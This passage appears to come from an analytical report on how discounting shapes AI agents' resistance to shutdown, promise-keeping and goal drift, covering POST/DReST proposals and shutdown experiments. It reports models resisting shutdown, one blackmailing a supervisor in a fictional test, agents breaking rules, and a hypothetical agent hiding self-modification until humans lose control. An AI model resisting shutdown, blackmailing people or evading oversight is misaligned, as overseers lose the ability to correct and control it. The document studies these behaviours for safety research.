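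The second theorem suggests that indifference about the button will be rare. It assumes complete preferences, so if the agent prefers neither of two options, it is exactly indifferent between them, and any improvement to one makes it prefer that one. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it always prefers more facts in a run of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent about at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about whether the button is pressed.

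The third theorem is about patient agents, which will give up some early reward for a larger one later. We can compare a long run with a short one that ends in shutdown.

1. Suppose the agent prefers the long run. It likes a version with less reward early and enough extra later even better. It therefore prefers this version to the short run too, and will give up early reward to prevent the shutdown.
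2. Suppose it prefers the short run. It likes the long run less if it gets a little more early and much less later. It therefore prefers the short run to this version too, and will give up the extra early reward to cause the shutdown.
3. If it is indifferent between the two runs, both conclusions follow.

The more patient the agent is, the more early reward it will give up for the same later gain. In Thornley's example, the agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step and none at the first to discovering 50 at the first and none at the second. If a second step without discoveries is worth no more to it than being off, it will give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second.

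The agent in that example doesn't need to be very patient. An agent that halves the value of a reward at each step still values the 101 facts at 50.5. Thornley thinks deliberately making agents impatient has some promise, but points out that it also makes them less useful. Even a slightly patient agent will give up something to influence the button, so the designer has to make sure that influencing it always requires giving up more than the agent is willing to.

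Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An order can change an agent's preferences because it is evidence that something may be going badly wrong, and because an agent that cares about what people want may not want to disobey them.

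In the two cases above, this would mean changing the 16 and the 30 while leaving the discount function unchanged. A large enough change would make the agent comply at any discount rate. This is a good reply for agents that care about the harm the order warns of, but it doesn't help with agents that don't. Thorstad accepts that his opponents could assume such indifferent agents, but says they would have to defend the assumption.

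Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that depends directly on patience. Their agent is in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or carry on, perhaps to a state it can return to repeatedly. For any set of rewards that makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for that repeatable state means shutting down is no longer best, if the discount factor is close enough to 1. Krakovna and Kramar treat all sets of rewards that fit the training equally well as equally likely, so when there are many repeatable states, most sets favour staying on. Thorstad replies that training does shape behaviour in new situations, and that a model which has learned not to steal one kind of snake probably won't steal another. His reply weakens the claim about how likely resistance is, but doesn't affect the link between patience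 and repeated rewards.

### What staying on is worth to a mixture

An agent with a mixture of exponential discounts can look impatient and still lose a lot of value if it is shut down. Suppose an agent with the mostly impatient mixture (weight 0.9 on a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.1 on 0.999) gets a reward of 1 at every step while it is running, starting now, and nothing after shutdown. Running forever is worth about 102 to it, and 100 of that comes from the patient part.

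An exponential agent with the same one-step discount would value it at 1/(1 − 0.55), or about 2.2. An evaluator who measured only the first step would therefore underestimate how much the agent will give up to stay on by a factor of about 46.

| Discounting | Running for 1,000 steps | Running forever |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.55 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 7.5 | Infinite |
| 0.9 on 0.5 and 0.1 on 0.999 | 65 | 102 |
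| The same mixture after five steps of updating | 493 | 780 |

The hyperbolic agent's total grows so slowly that it reaches only about 14 after a million steps. The mixture is therefore the bigger concern for an agent with a realistic lifetime.

If the agent updates its weights, the patient part's share rises from 10% to 78% after five steps, and staying on is then worth about 780. With fixed weights, staying on is still worth 102. But at the start, both agents would plan to resist a shutdown at step 5 if resisting made them lose up to 780 in value at that time. If they would lose 400, the agent with fixed weights plans to resist and then complies, as in the second case above, while the agent that updates its weights resists. If they would lose only 50, both resist, and no preference reversal prevents it.

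These figures depend heavily on the patient part, which is the hardest to measure. If its discount factor were 0.99 instead of 0.999, staying on would be worth about 12, and if it were 0.9999, about 1,000. The three versions have almost the same discount curve over the first ten steps. A better approach is to measure the value of staying on directly, by asking how large an immediate reward the agent would need to stop now, in a task long enough for the patient part to matter.

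Patience also strengthens an agent's wish to be shut down. If an agent with the same mixture received a reward of −1 at each step, staying on would be worth −102 to it, and it would accept a large penalty to be turned off. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* describes an agent of this general kind, designed by Jarryd Martin and colleagues in 2016, that enters a "death" state as soon as it can. Thornley counts it as a failure too if an agent causes the button to be pressed, partly because such an agent wouldn't be much use.

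### When the agent discounts because it might be shut down

The analysis so far assumes that the agent's actions can't change its discount function. But if the agent discounts later rewards only because it might be shut down before receiving them, then the hazard rate is the chance of shutdown, and disabling the shutdown switch changes the discount function.

Two agents could each earn a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps. Both discount by a factor of 0.9 per step, so they value the run at about 10 and make the same choices between dated rewards. The first agent discounts only because it has a 10% chance of being shut down before each next step. Without that risk, the run would be worth 100 to it, so it would give up as much as about 90 in reward to disable the off switch. The second agent simply prefers rewards sooner and faces no risk of shutdown, so it would give up nothing to disable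 the switch.

To tell the two agents apart, an evaluator can change the real chance of shutdown, make sure the agent knows, and measure its discounting again. If the chance falls from 10% to 5%, the first agent's discount factor should rise to 0.95 and the second's should stay at 0.9. The agent whose factor changes has a reason to interfere with the switch, even if it looked impatient before.

Suppose the agent thinks its chance of shutdown at each step is either 50%, with probability 0.9, or 0.1%, with probability 0.1. This gives the same discount curve as the mostly impatient mixture, but now the agent becomes more confident that the chance is 0.1% with each step it survives.

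| | At the start | After surviving ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the next 100 steps | 11 | 94 |
| Gain from removing all risk of shutdown | 89 | 6 |
| Loss if it obeys an order to stop now | 11 | 94 |

At the start, the agent has a strong motive to disable the switch before anybody uses it, but would lose little by obeying a shutdown order. After ten steps without an order, it sees little reason to tamper with a switch that people hardly ever use, but would lose almost the whole run by obeying one. An evaluator should therefore look for tampering early and disobedience late, since a test for only one of them, at only one time, could miss the problem.

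This assumes that the agent understands it can affect the chance of shutdown. If nothing it did in training could change when its episodes ended, it may have learned the discount curve without learning that the risk is avoidable, though it could still work that out later.

### Removing the preference for a longer run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. The agent would have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a whole run of the agent and its length is the time until shutdown. It would prefer some runs to others of the same length, but have no preference between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. In practice, it would pick between lengths at random.

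Picking at random between resisting and obeying shutdown would be bad, but Thornley argues that a competent agent never faces so simple a choice, because whatever it does, it should think that shutdown could come early or late. He then assumes that an agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. (Someone who likes all the flavours in an ice cream shop equally won't bribe the owner to rig a wheel that picks one.) From this he proves that a POST agent never gives anything up to change the chances of different trajectory lengths, a property he calls Neutrality.

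His example is an agent that wants only to make paperclips.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip at either length, so the neutral agent allows it.

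The same reasoning settles the second case at the start of this section, if the 30 is only what the agent earns by still being on. For each length, the agent loses 16 by resisting and gains nothing. Discounting multiplies that loss by a positive number, so resisting looks bad on both Monday and Tuesday, whatever the discount function is. The agent never plans to resist, so it has no such plan to reverse and no reason to bind itself.

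The first case is harder. Suppose the later loss of 30 is that the operators will shut the agent down for good if it ignores the order so that it can finish its job. An ordinary agent counts this loss, so on Monday it plans to comply. A neutral agent gives the loss no weight because it comes only from a shorter run. Finishing the job is worth 16 however long the run is, so the agent plans to ignore the order and then ignores it. POST removes the reversal only because the agent no longer starts with the good plan, which was to comply.

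Thornley discusses a similar weakness. A neutral agent can work honestly for $1, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it stays on, it earns another $100. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but the agent steals because stealing yields $1 more at each trajectory length. Thornley replies that people can still shut the agent down and then retrain it to dislike theft. Retraining would also work in the first case if the agent learned to dislike ignoring orders as such, but that requires training the aversion that POST was supposed to make less necessary.

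POST doesn't remove time preference either. Thornley notes that a designer can make a neutral agent act as if each run length had whatever probability the designer chose. These probabilities work like a discount function, because a reward at step 10 counts only in runs that last at least ten steps. The discount function could be a mixture of exponentials. Lengths are measured from the start of the run, so the agent drops the lengths it has already passed and keeps the probabilities of the rest in the same proportions. This meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition, so the passing of time alone causes no preference reversals. The agent also treats the probabilities as fixed, so it has no motive to improve them.

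News can still make the agent's later choices conflict with its plans. Suppose the agent will soon learn whether staying on would be profitable. Before the news, it would build a robot that prevents shutdown only if the news is good, provided that this took few enough resources, because its long runs would then mostly be the profitable ones. After the news, it wouldn't give up resources to resist shutdown, whatever it had learned. This resembles the second case with a sophisticated agent, where the danger lies in what the agent can set up in advance. Thornley thinks it won't be a serious problem, because such preparations use up resources and a neutral agent won't spend more to hide them.

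Another gap is that a POST agent's helpers might resist shutdown. Thornley and his coauthors accept that such an agent would create helpers if that looked worthwhile for every trajectory length. Exact copies would be neutral too, but helpers of a different kind might not be.

Thorstad's main complaint about POST is that it makes agents less useful. In a game of two steps that the agent can extend to five by pressing a button, a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however much reward the extra steps contain. Thornley's answer would be that real choices involve uncertain lengths, and there a neutral agent can still invest. In his example, the agent chooses between $1 now and $3 a step later, which it gets only if it is still running. If it gives the two lengths equal weight, it waits for the $3. That answers the worry about long-term planning. But if more time were plainly useful and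 the agent had to give up even a little to get it, a neutral agent wouldn't do so, so some loss of usefulness seems unavoidable.

### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to train POST, called "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", or DReST. The agent repeats a task many times and receives less reward each time it chooses a run of the same length again. The discount is therefore for repetition, not delay. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to vary the length at random and do as well as it can within each length. They found that the method worked on simple agents that move around a grid.

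In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended this to neural networks and language models. In April they reported that a language model had become almost perfectly neutral. In October they found that the order of the options had produced part of that result, and they repeated the experiments with bigger models and random ordering.

The new results in *Towards shutdownable agents* are more modest. The grid agents scored about 0.75 and ordinary agents scored 0 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the same length and 1 means choosing two lengths equally often. The grid agents were 11% to 17% better at collecting coins within their chosen length, perhaps because randomness in training stopped them from memorising particular grids. Four language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 after DReST training, compared with 0.06 or less after training with an ordinary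 reward.

A harder test examined whether the language models would give up points to delay shutdown, which the training had never covered. In one prompt, shutdown has a 65% chance of coming after 60,000 steps and a 35% chance of coming after 110,000. The model's work would score 3 with the earlier date and 9 with the later one. The model can write a script that raises the chance of the later date to 75% but lowers these scores to 1 and 7. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would decline because its work would score two points less whichever date shutdown came.

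| Share of answers that pay to delay shutdown | Ordinary reward | DReST | Ordinary reward, small gain | DReST, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training had an effect in every model, and the effect was larger when the models had little to gain by delaying shutdown. More randomness alone would only move the rates towards 50%, so it can't explain why Qwen3-14B's rate fell below that. But a fully neutral agent would never give anything up to delay shutdown, and on the main test all four models still did so in about two thirds of answers or more. This training therefore only weakens the motive to resist shutdown, though POST may remove it in theory.

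An impatient model could give some of the same answers as a neutral one. If the model values a point at 110,000 steps at less than about 81% of a point at 60,000, the script in the example is no longer worth writing, and declining to write it isn't evidence of neutrality. Impatience is an unlikely explanation for the effect of DReST, since the trained models chose the longer run about as often as the shorter one when choosing directly between them. An evaluator could distinguish impatience from neutrality by moving the two dates closer together while keeping the scores and probabilities the same. An impatient model should then write the script more often, while a neutral one should still decline.

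### What the shutdown tests can separate

None of the main shutdown tests from 2025 and 2026 measures discounting, but they provide some evidence about two other explanations for resisting shutdown: unclear instructions and the drive to finish a task.

In the maths experiment mentioned earlier, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. Three of the most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept themselves running in 88% to 95% of trials. As Thorstad recounts, a plain instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The Google DeepMind team that ended the resistance by explaining how to let the shutdown happen also ended it by giving a reason, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace the model. If the resistance had come mainly from a preference for staying on, that reason should have increased it. Unclear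 instructions and an unfinished task explain the results better.

In another experiment, Claude 4 read in fictional emails that a supervisor would shut it down at 5 pm, and it blackmailed him to prevent the shutdown. As in the two cases above, the model had advance notice. But researchers could learn about its time preference only by varying how much notice it had and when it would get what it stood to gain.

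Biyani and colleagues also ran their tests without letting models check who had sent the order. Disobedience on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Fable 5, so doubt about the sender can strongly affect whether a model obeys. Models can also fail by obeying too readily. When the researchers hid fake shutdown orders in files that the models read during their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

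Doubt about whether the order was genuine doesn't explain all of the disobedience. In sessions recorded from real developers, 61% of the disobedient responses came after the model had confirmed that it was. The model's most common stated reason there was that the task took priority (26%), and in another 8% it said that the work was nearly finished. Disobedience was lowest on all three sets of tasks when the order said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. The test can't distinguish a drive to finish from the first of the two cases, because this result fits both: cancelling the task also removes the immediate reward for finishing it.

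A better test would change one thing at a time.

| Change to the test | If the agent discounts with fixed weights, as in the first case | If it is driven to finish | If the order is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the finished task later, with the same work left | Resists less | No change | No change |
| Bring the penalty for resisting nearer | Resists less | Little change | Little change |
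| Explain exactly how to stop, and why | Little change | Little change | Resists less |
| Ask for its choice in advance, then give the order | Plans to comply, then resists | Same choice both times | Same choice both times |

The last row is the two-date test described earlier, with obeying and resisting as the options. In the advance round, the agent should commit through an action, such as choosing a setting that it can change later. Biyani and colleagues look only at the immediate response to each order, so to show a preference changing over time, their method would need a live agent.

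Their test also starts when the shutdown order arrives. They point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operators into never giving the order. We should expect this kind of resistance from an agent that accepts an early loss to stay on later, so the second case needs its own test, with a switch that the agent can reach before anybody tries to use it.

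## Judging the effect on promises, agreements and long plans

Keeping a commitment often means carrying on with something that has become less attractive since the agent agreed to it. An agent with fixed weights may therefore break a promise it made sincerely. The same agent may still reliably keep an agreement with no end date. It may also abandon a long plan for reasons unrelated to discounting.

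### A single promise

Suppose an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + t), with t in days, promises a client on Monday to do a job on Tuesday. The client will pay 30 on Wednesday, but the agent must give up other work that would earn it 16 on Tuesday (the amounts are from Miller and Yampolskiy's example). On Monday the agent intends to keep the promise, because it values the job at 10 and the other work at 8. On Tuesday it values them at 15 and 16, so it does the other work.

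If keeping a promise brings a loss of c on the due date and a gain of b after a further delay d, the agent defaults when c is more than b × D(d). A penalty at delay s after the due date prevents this if it is larger than (c − b × D(d))/D(s). Here c − b × D(d) is 1, so the client needs a penalty of more than 1 on Tuesday, more than 2 on Wednesday, or more than 8 a week after the due date.

Late penalties work better on the mostly impatient mixture (weight 0.9 on a discount factor of 0.5 and 0.1 on 0.999). Suppose such an agent agrees, ten steps ahead, to do a job that costs 16 and pays 20 one step later. When the time comes, it values the payment at about 11, which is 5 less than the cost. To make the agent do the job, an immediate penalty must be at least 5, and a penalty ten steps later must be about 50. A penalty a hundred steps later needs to be only about 55, because after the first ten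 steps almost all the remaining weight comes from the patient part, which falls slowly.

A deposit is harder to set because the agent has to hand it over in advance. Say the agent hands over x on Monday and gets it back when it does the job on Tuesday. Any deposit above 1 will make it keep the promise. But on Monday the agent counts a day without the deposit as a loss of x/2, and it values the agreement at only 2 more than the other work, so it won't hand over more than 4. If the client returns the deposit on Wednesday instead, the amount has to be between 2 and 3. If the client holds it until Thursday, no deposit works, because preventing the default takes more than 3 and the agent won't hand over more than about 2.67.

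An agent can break a promise without a preference reversal. If the client pays in advance, the agent has nothing left to gain on Tuesday, so an agent that cares only about these rewards will default however patient it is, and on Monday it already intends to. An evaluator can test for this by offering the same contract with and without a penalty clause. An agent that intends to default will choose the contract without the penalty, while a sophisticated agent that expects its preferences to reverse will choose the one with it.

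### Repeated dealings

Suppose an agreement pays the agent 1 at every step as long as both sides keep to it. The agent can cheat at any step for an extra one-time gain, but its partner will then never deal with it again. It should cheat only if the gain is larger than the discounted value of all payments from the next step onwards.

Those payments are worth about 100.8 to the mostly impatient mixture, with 99.9 of that coming from the patient part, but only 1.2 to an exponential agent with the same one-step discount. Someone who measured only the first step would expect both agents to cheat for a gain of 2. Even if the partner takes ten steps to notice the cheating, the lost payments are still worth about 98.9 to the mixture, compared with 0.003 to the exponential agent. Like the value of staying on, these figures depend on the patient part's discount factor. If it were 0.99, the payments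 would be worth only 10.8 to the mixture.

With fixed weights, the agent makes the same comparison at every date. The payments always start one step from now and go on forever, so they are worth 100.8 every day. If the agent turns down a gain of 50 today, it will turn down the same gain next year. A single promise is different because the cost and the payment both get closer, which changes how much each counts relative to the other.

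A rare, large temptation can still cause a reversal. Ten steps ahead, the agent wants its later self to refuse any gain below about 990, because the patient part of the mixture dominates at that distance. When the temptation arrives, the agent refuses only gains below 100.8. A partner who can foresee such a temptation should therefore treat refusing it as a single promise and attach a penalty for breaking it.

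The figure of 100.8 also assumes that the agent expects to go on cooperating. Suppose the gain from cheating is 50 and the agent expects to cheat at the next step anyway. Waiting until then is worth 0.55 × 51, or about 28, so it should cheat now. For any gain between 1.2 and 100.8, the agent has good reason to be honest if it expects to stay honest, and to cheat at once if it expects to cheat anyway. If there is a known end date, a sophisticated agent will cheat at the last step, and therefore at the one before, and so on back to the start. For the exponential agent, both limits of the range are 1.2, so its expectations about itself make no difference.

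*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) gives a similar account of willpower in people. It compares a person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. A later self can't punish an earlier one, but if today's self breaks a rule, later selves lose confidence that the rule will hold and have less reason to keep it. For example, a recovering alcoholic refuses one drink because taking it would make it harder to believe they will stay sober.

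Treating one choice as settling many others helps because hyperbolic curves fall slowly at long delays. Ainslie compares a hyperbolic and an exponential discounter who both value a reward of 10, due in ten days, at 1. If four such rewards are due at ten-day intervals, the hyperbolic discounter values the series at 2.15 and the exponential one at 1.11. With ten rewards, the values are 3.08 and 1.11.

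The agent that broke its promise to the client would keep it if the same job came up every week and the agent treated this Tuesday's choice as also settling next Tuesday's. Taking the other work both times is worth 16 + 16/8 = 18, while doing the job both times is worth 30/2 + 30/9, or about 18.3. Experiments support the general idea. In a study that Ainslie describes, more students chose larger, later payments when they made five choices at once than when they expected to make them one at a time. He and John Monterosso found a similar effect in rats choosing between amounts of sugar water, which suggests that it doesn't depend on culture or on reasoning about oneself.

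The agent may be tempted to take the other work this week and resolve to do the job from next week, which is worth 16 + 30/9, or 19.3. It keeps its promise only if it believes that breaking the promise this week would make it likely to do the same next week. Ainslie thinks people are especially good at finding exceptions, such as New Year's Eve or a birthday. He also thinks it is easier to give up drinking than to eat less, because the line between some drinking and none is clear. For an AI agent, a rule with a clear boundary, such as never missing a delivery date, should also be easier to keep than a rule against missing too many.

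Ainslie objects that a mixture of two exponentials explains self-control only if the person already has a patient component, and he thinks people have to learn that patience. This is a reasonable objection to a theory of how children develop, but a designer can give an AI agent a patient component with a discount factor of 0.999 from the start.

### Why agents abandon long plans

An agent may drop a plan because a sooner reward has come within reach, because it has forgotten part of the plan, or because its goal has changed. In all three cases, an observer sees an agent that planned one thing and later did another. Recent studies of language models give much more evidence for forgetting and goal changes than for the pull of a sooner reward.

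Agents commonly forget things during long tasks. When the record of an agent's work becomes too long for the model to process, the surrounding software usually has the model replace it with a summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules, including a ban on using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover much of what it was told to build from its own files, but the other two kinds of instruction may exist only in the conversation.

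However, agents can break rules that no summary has removed. Salle and colleagues found that cheating began before the first summary, when the agents could still see all the rules. Summaries can also introduce false information. According to *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), a model may invent a plan while writing a summary, and the agent can't later distinguish that plan from an established fact. The agent could then depart from its original plan while trying to follow it.

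Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated share portfolio. In one version, the models pursued profit for a while and then had to return to their main goal of cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profit, the worse they were at switching back. When the researchers replaced the profit phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the models' own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of replies. These results suggest that the models' copying of patterns in their own past behaviour mattered more than distance from the original instruction, although most of the correlations behind this conclusion weren't statistically significant.

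Newer models resist drift better but can inherit it from other models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, many continued to drift. In a harder version of the task, most of them recognised the right goal and bought suitable shares with new money, but failed to sell the unsuitable shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from the drift it inherited.

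Conflicting values can produce drift too. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and then 12 tasks in random order. When the rule favoured speed over a security check and comments in the code favoured security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the rule to breaking it every time by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted little. No reward was coming nearer in either case, so discounting can't explain the change.

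None of these four experiments varied when a reward would arrive, so they can't show whether reversals also occur. An evaluator who sees an agent abandon a plan can make one change at a time.

| Change | Preference reversal | Forgetting | Goal drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put both rewards off by the same delay | Returns to the plan | No change | No change |
| Repeat the original instruction | No change | Returns to the plan | May return in part |
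| Give a fresh copy the original instruction, with the sooner reward just as near | Departs from the plan | Keeps to the plan | Keeps to the plan |

The first change is the most informative. If the evaluator moves the rewards to Thursday and Friday, the agent that takes 16 on Tuesday over 30 on Wednesday prefers the 30 again, because the rewards are then worth 5.3 and 7.5 to it. An agent that has forgotten its instructions or changed its goal has no reason to switch back. Asking the agent what it is trying to do can also help. Arike and colleagues found that models that drifted more were more likely to state the wrong goal at the end, whereas an agent whose preferences have reversed should still be able to state its original plan.

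### Rewriting the discount function

A sophisticated agent that expects to break its own plans might try to change its later preferences. One way is to adopt Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten hyperbola, 1/(1 + t + m), where m counts the periods since the change.

For any mixture, including the hyperbola, replacing D(t) with D(t + m) has the same effect as updating the weights, because it multiplies the weight on each discount factor γ by γ^m.

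The rewritten agent discounts less and less steeply as m grows, but it doesn't become exponential. *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, a blog post by abramdemski (2012), predicts this flattening for any hyperbolic agent that can modify itself perfectly. The post also suggests that an agent could become consistent in the opposite way, by accepting the impatience of its later selves. Miller and Yampolskiy would reply that an agent can't prefer its future preferences to its present ones, because the future ones would then be its present ones. That seems right for an agent that chooses its own preferences, but further training could still push an agent toward that impatience.

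Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not make the change, at least at first.

1. Its creators may have prevented it from altering its preferences.
2. It may dislike the change itself, or the change may interfere with another of its goals.
3. It may have easier ways to control its later self.
4. It may want to hide its ability to modify itself until humans no longer control it.
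5. It may have something more urgent to do. Their example is an AI racing to claim resources in an expanding universe, where even a few nanoseconds' delay puts some out of reach forever.
6. It may have no reliable measure of m, because time passes at different rates for observers who move very fast or are near a black hole.

The problem with clocks can also arise in an ordinary situation. Suppose two copies of an agent make the change at the same time and an operator then pauses one of them for a day. If each counts only the time it has been running, the paused copy has m = 0 and the other has m = 1. Both are then offered 16 now or 30 tomorrow. The paused copy values these at 16 and 15 and takes the 16, while the other values them at 8 and 10 and waits.

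Miller and Yampolskiy note that many theorists expect an advanced AI to be rational from the start or to make itself so. If they are right, we might expect any capable agent to modify itself to stop discounting hyperbolically. The best argument for this is that preference reversals leave an agent worse off by its own standards. A naive agent that is due to receive 16 on Tuesday would pay 1 on Monday to exchange it for 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it would pay another 0.5 to change back. It ends up with its original 16, minus 1.5 in fees, and a trader could repeat this.

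But an agent has a reason to edit its discount function only if it foresees the loss, which a naive agent doesn't. A sophisticated agent foresees the loss but can avoid it by refusing the first exchange. The benefit of editing may also be tiny, as with the mixture of 0.95 and 0.94, whose reversal window is almost too narrow to find. A language model that learned hyperbolic choices from human writing may have no discount function to edit.

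Even an agent that wants to change may never do so. The drawbacks of changing come immediately and the benefits come later, so a naive agent could keep postponing the change, as it does with other such tasks.

The claim is therefore plausible for an agent that foresees harmful reversals and can easily edit its preferences, but it doesn't hold for every capable agent.

### Commitments that expire or fade

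Under full updating, the first step's preferences determine everything that follows, so Pitis proposes two compromises. In the simpler one, N-step commitment, the agent updates its weights for N steps and then resets them to their starting values.

In the example of an agent that works or plays, resetting the weights at regular intervals makes the agent play once at the start of each period and work for the rest of it. Judged at the first step, this is worth 3.19 if the weights reset every 30 steps and 3.04 if they reset every ten, compared with 3.20 for playing once and then working forever. If they reset every five steps, it is worth only 2.78, less than the 3.00 from working all the time. Long periods lose very little because what happens after the first reset has little weight at the first step.

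The drawback is that the agent's preferences predictably reverse at every reset. A partner can rely on a promise due before the next reset, but should ask for a deposit or a penalty if the promise is due afterwards.

Historical discounting, the compromise described earlier, moves the weights part of the way back at every step, so it has no such dates. Old preferences lose influence gradually, at a rate set by η. In the version of the example where people come to value occasional play, an agent with η = 0.9 works for 14 steps after its first play before it takes up the new pattern. With η = 0.98 it works for 50 steps, and with η = 1 it never changes. A higher η makes the agent's plans more dependable but slows its response when people's preferences change. Because this agent gives up exact consistency at every step, its partners can never rely on it completely.

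### Which commitments an overseer should welcome

Making an agent more reliable can make it harder to correct. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. An overseer should therefore ask what would happen if the agent committed to the wrong thing.

| Commitment device | How the overseer can correct a mistake | Should the overseer allow it? |
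|---|---|---|
| A deposit or penalty that the overseer can waive | Waive it | Yes |
| Giving up a password or accepting a spending limit | Return the password or raise the limit | Yes |
| Keeping the rules in a file that only the overseer can edit | Edit the file | Yes |
| N-step commitment | Wait for the reset, or trigger it early | Yes, if N is small or the overseer controls the reset |
| Rewriting its own discount function | Find the change and reverse it | Only with permission and a saved copy of the original |
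| Making its later self less intelligent or less well informed | Possibly none, since the agent may no longer understand the correction | No |
| Starting a process that nobody can stop | None | No |

Keeping the rules in a file also helps with forgetting, because the agent can reread them after they have been lost from a summary. The sophisticated agent in the shutdown example started an unstoppable process when it arranged in advance for something to disable its switch.

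Miller and Yampolskiy describe how weakening a later self might work. The later self would know what its earlier self wanted and that the earlier self was better at making decisions, so it might follow the old plan for fear of choosing worse. An agent in that position could reject an overseer's correction for the same reason.

A similar risk arises when an agent keeps its rules by treating every choice as a precedent. Ainslie and Monterosso argue in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining* that this kind of self-control can become excessive and make people rigid. An agent that never misses a deadline, because one lapse would undermine all its future promises, might see an order to stop work as a lapse. The overseer can avoid this by having the agent promise from the start to meet every deadline unless the overseer releases it. Obeying the order then doesn't break the promise or weaken the agent's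 confidence in its other promises. The overseer should also release the agent from a few unimportant promises early on, to check that it stops.
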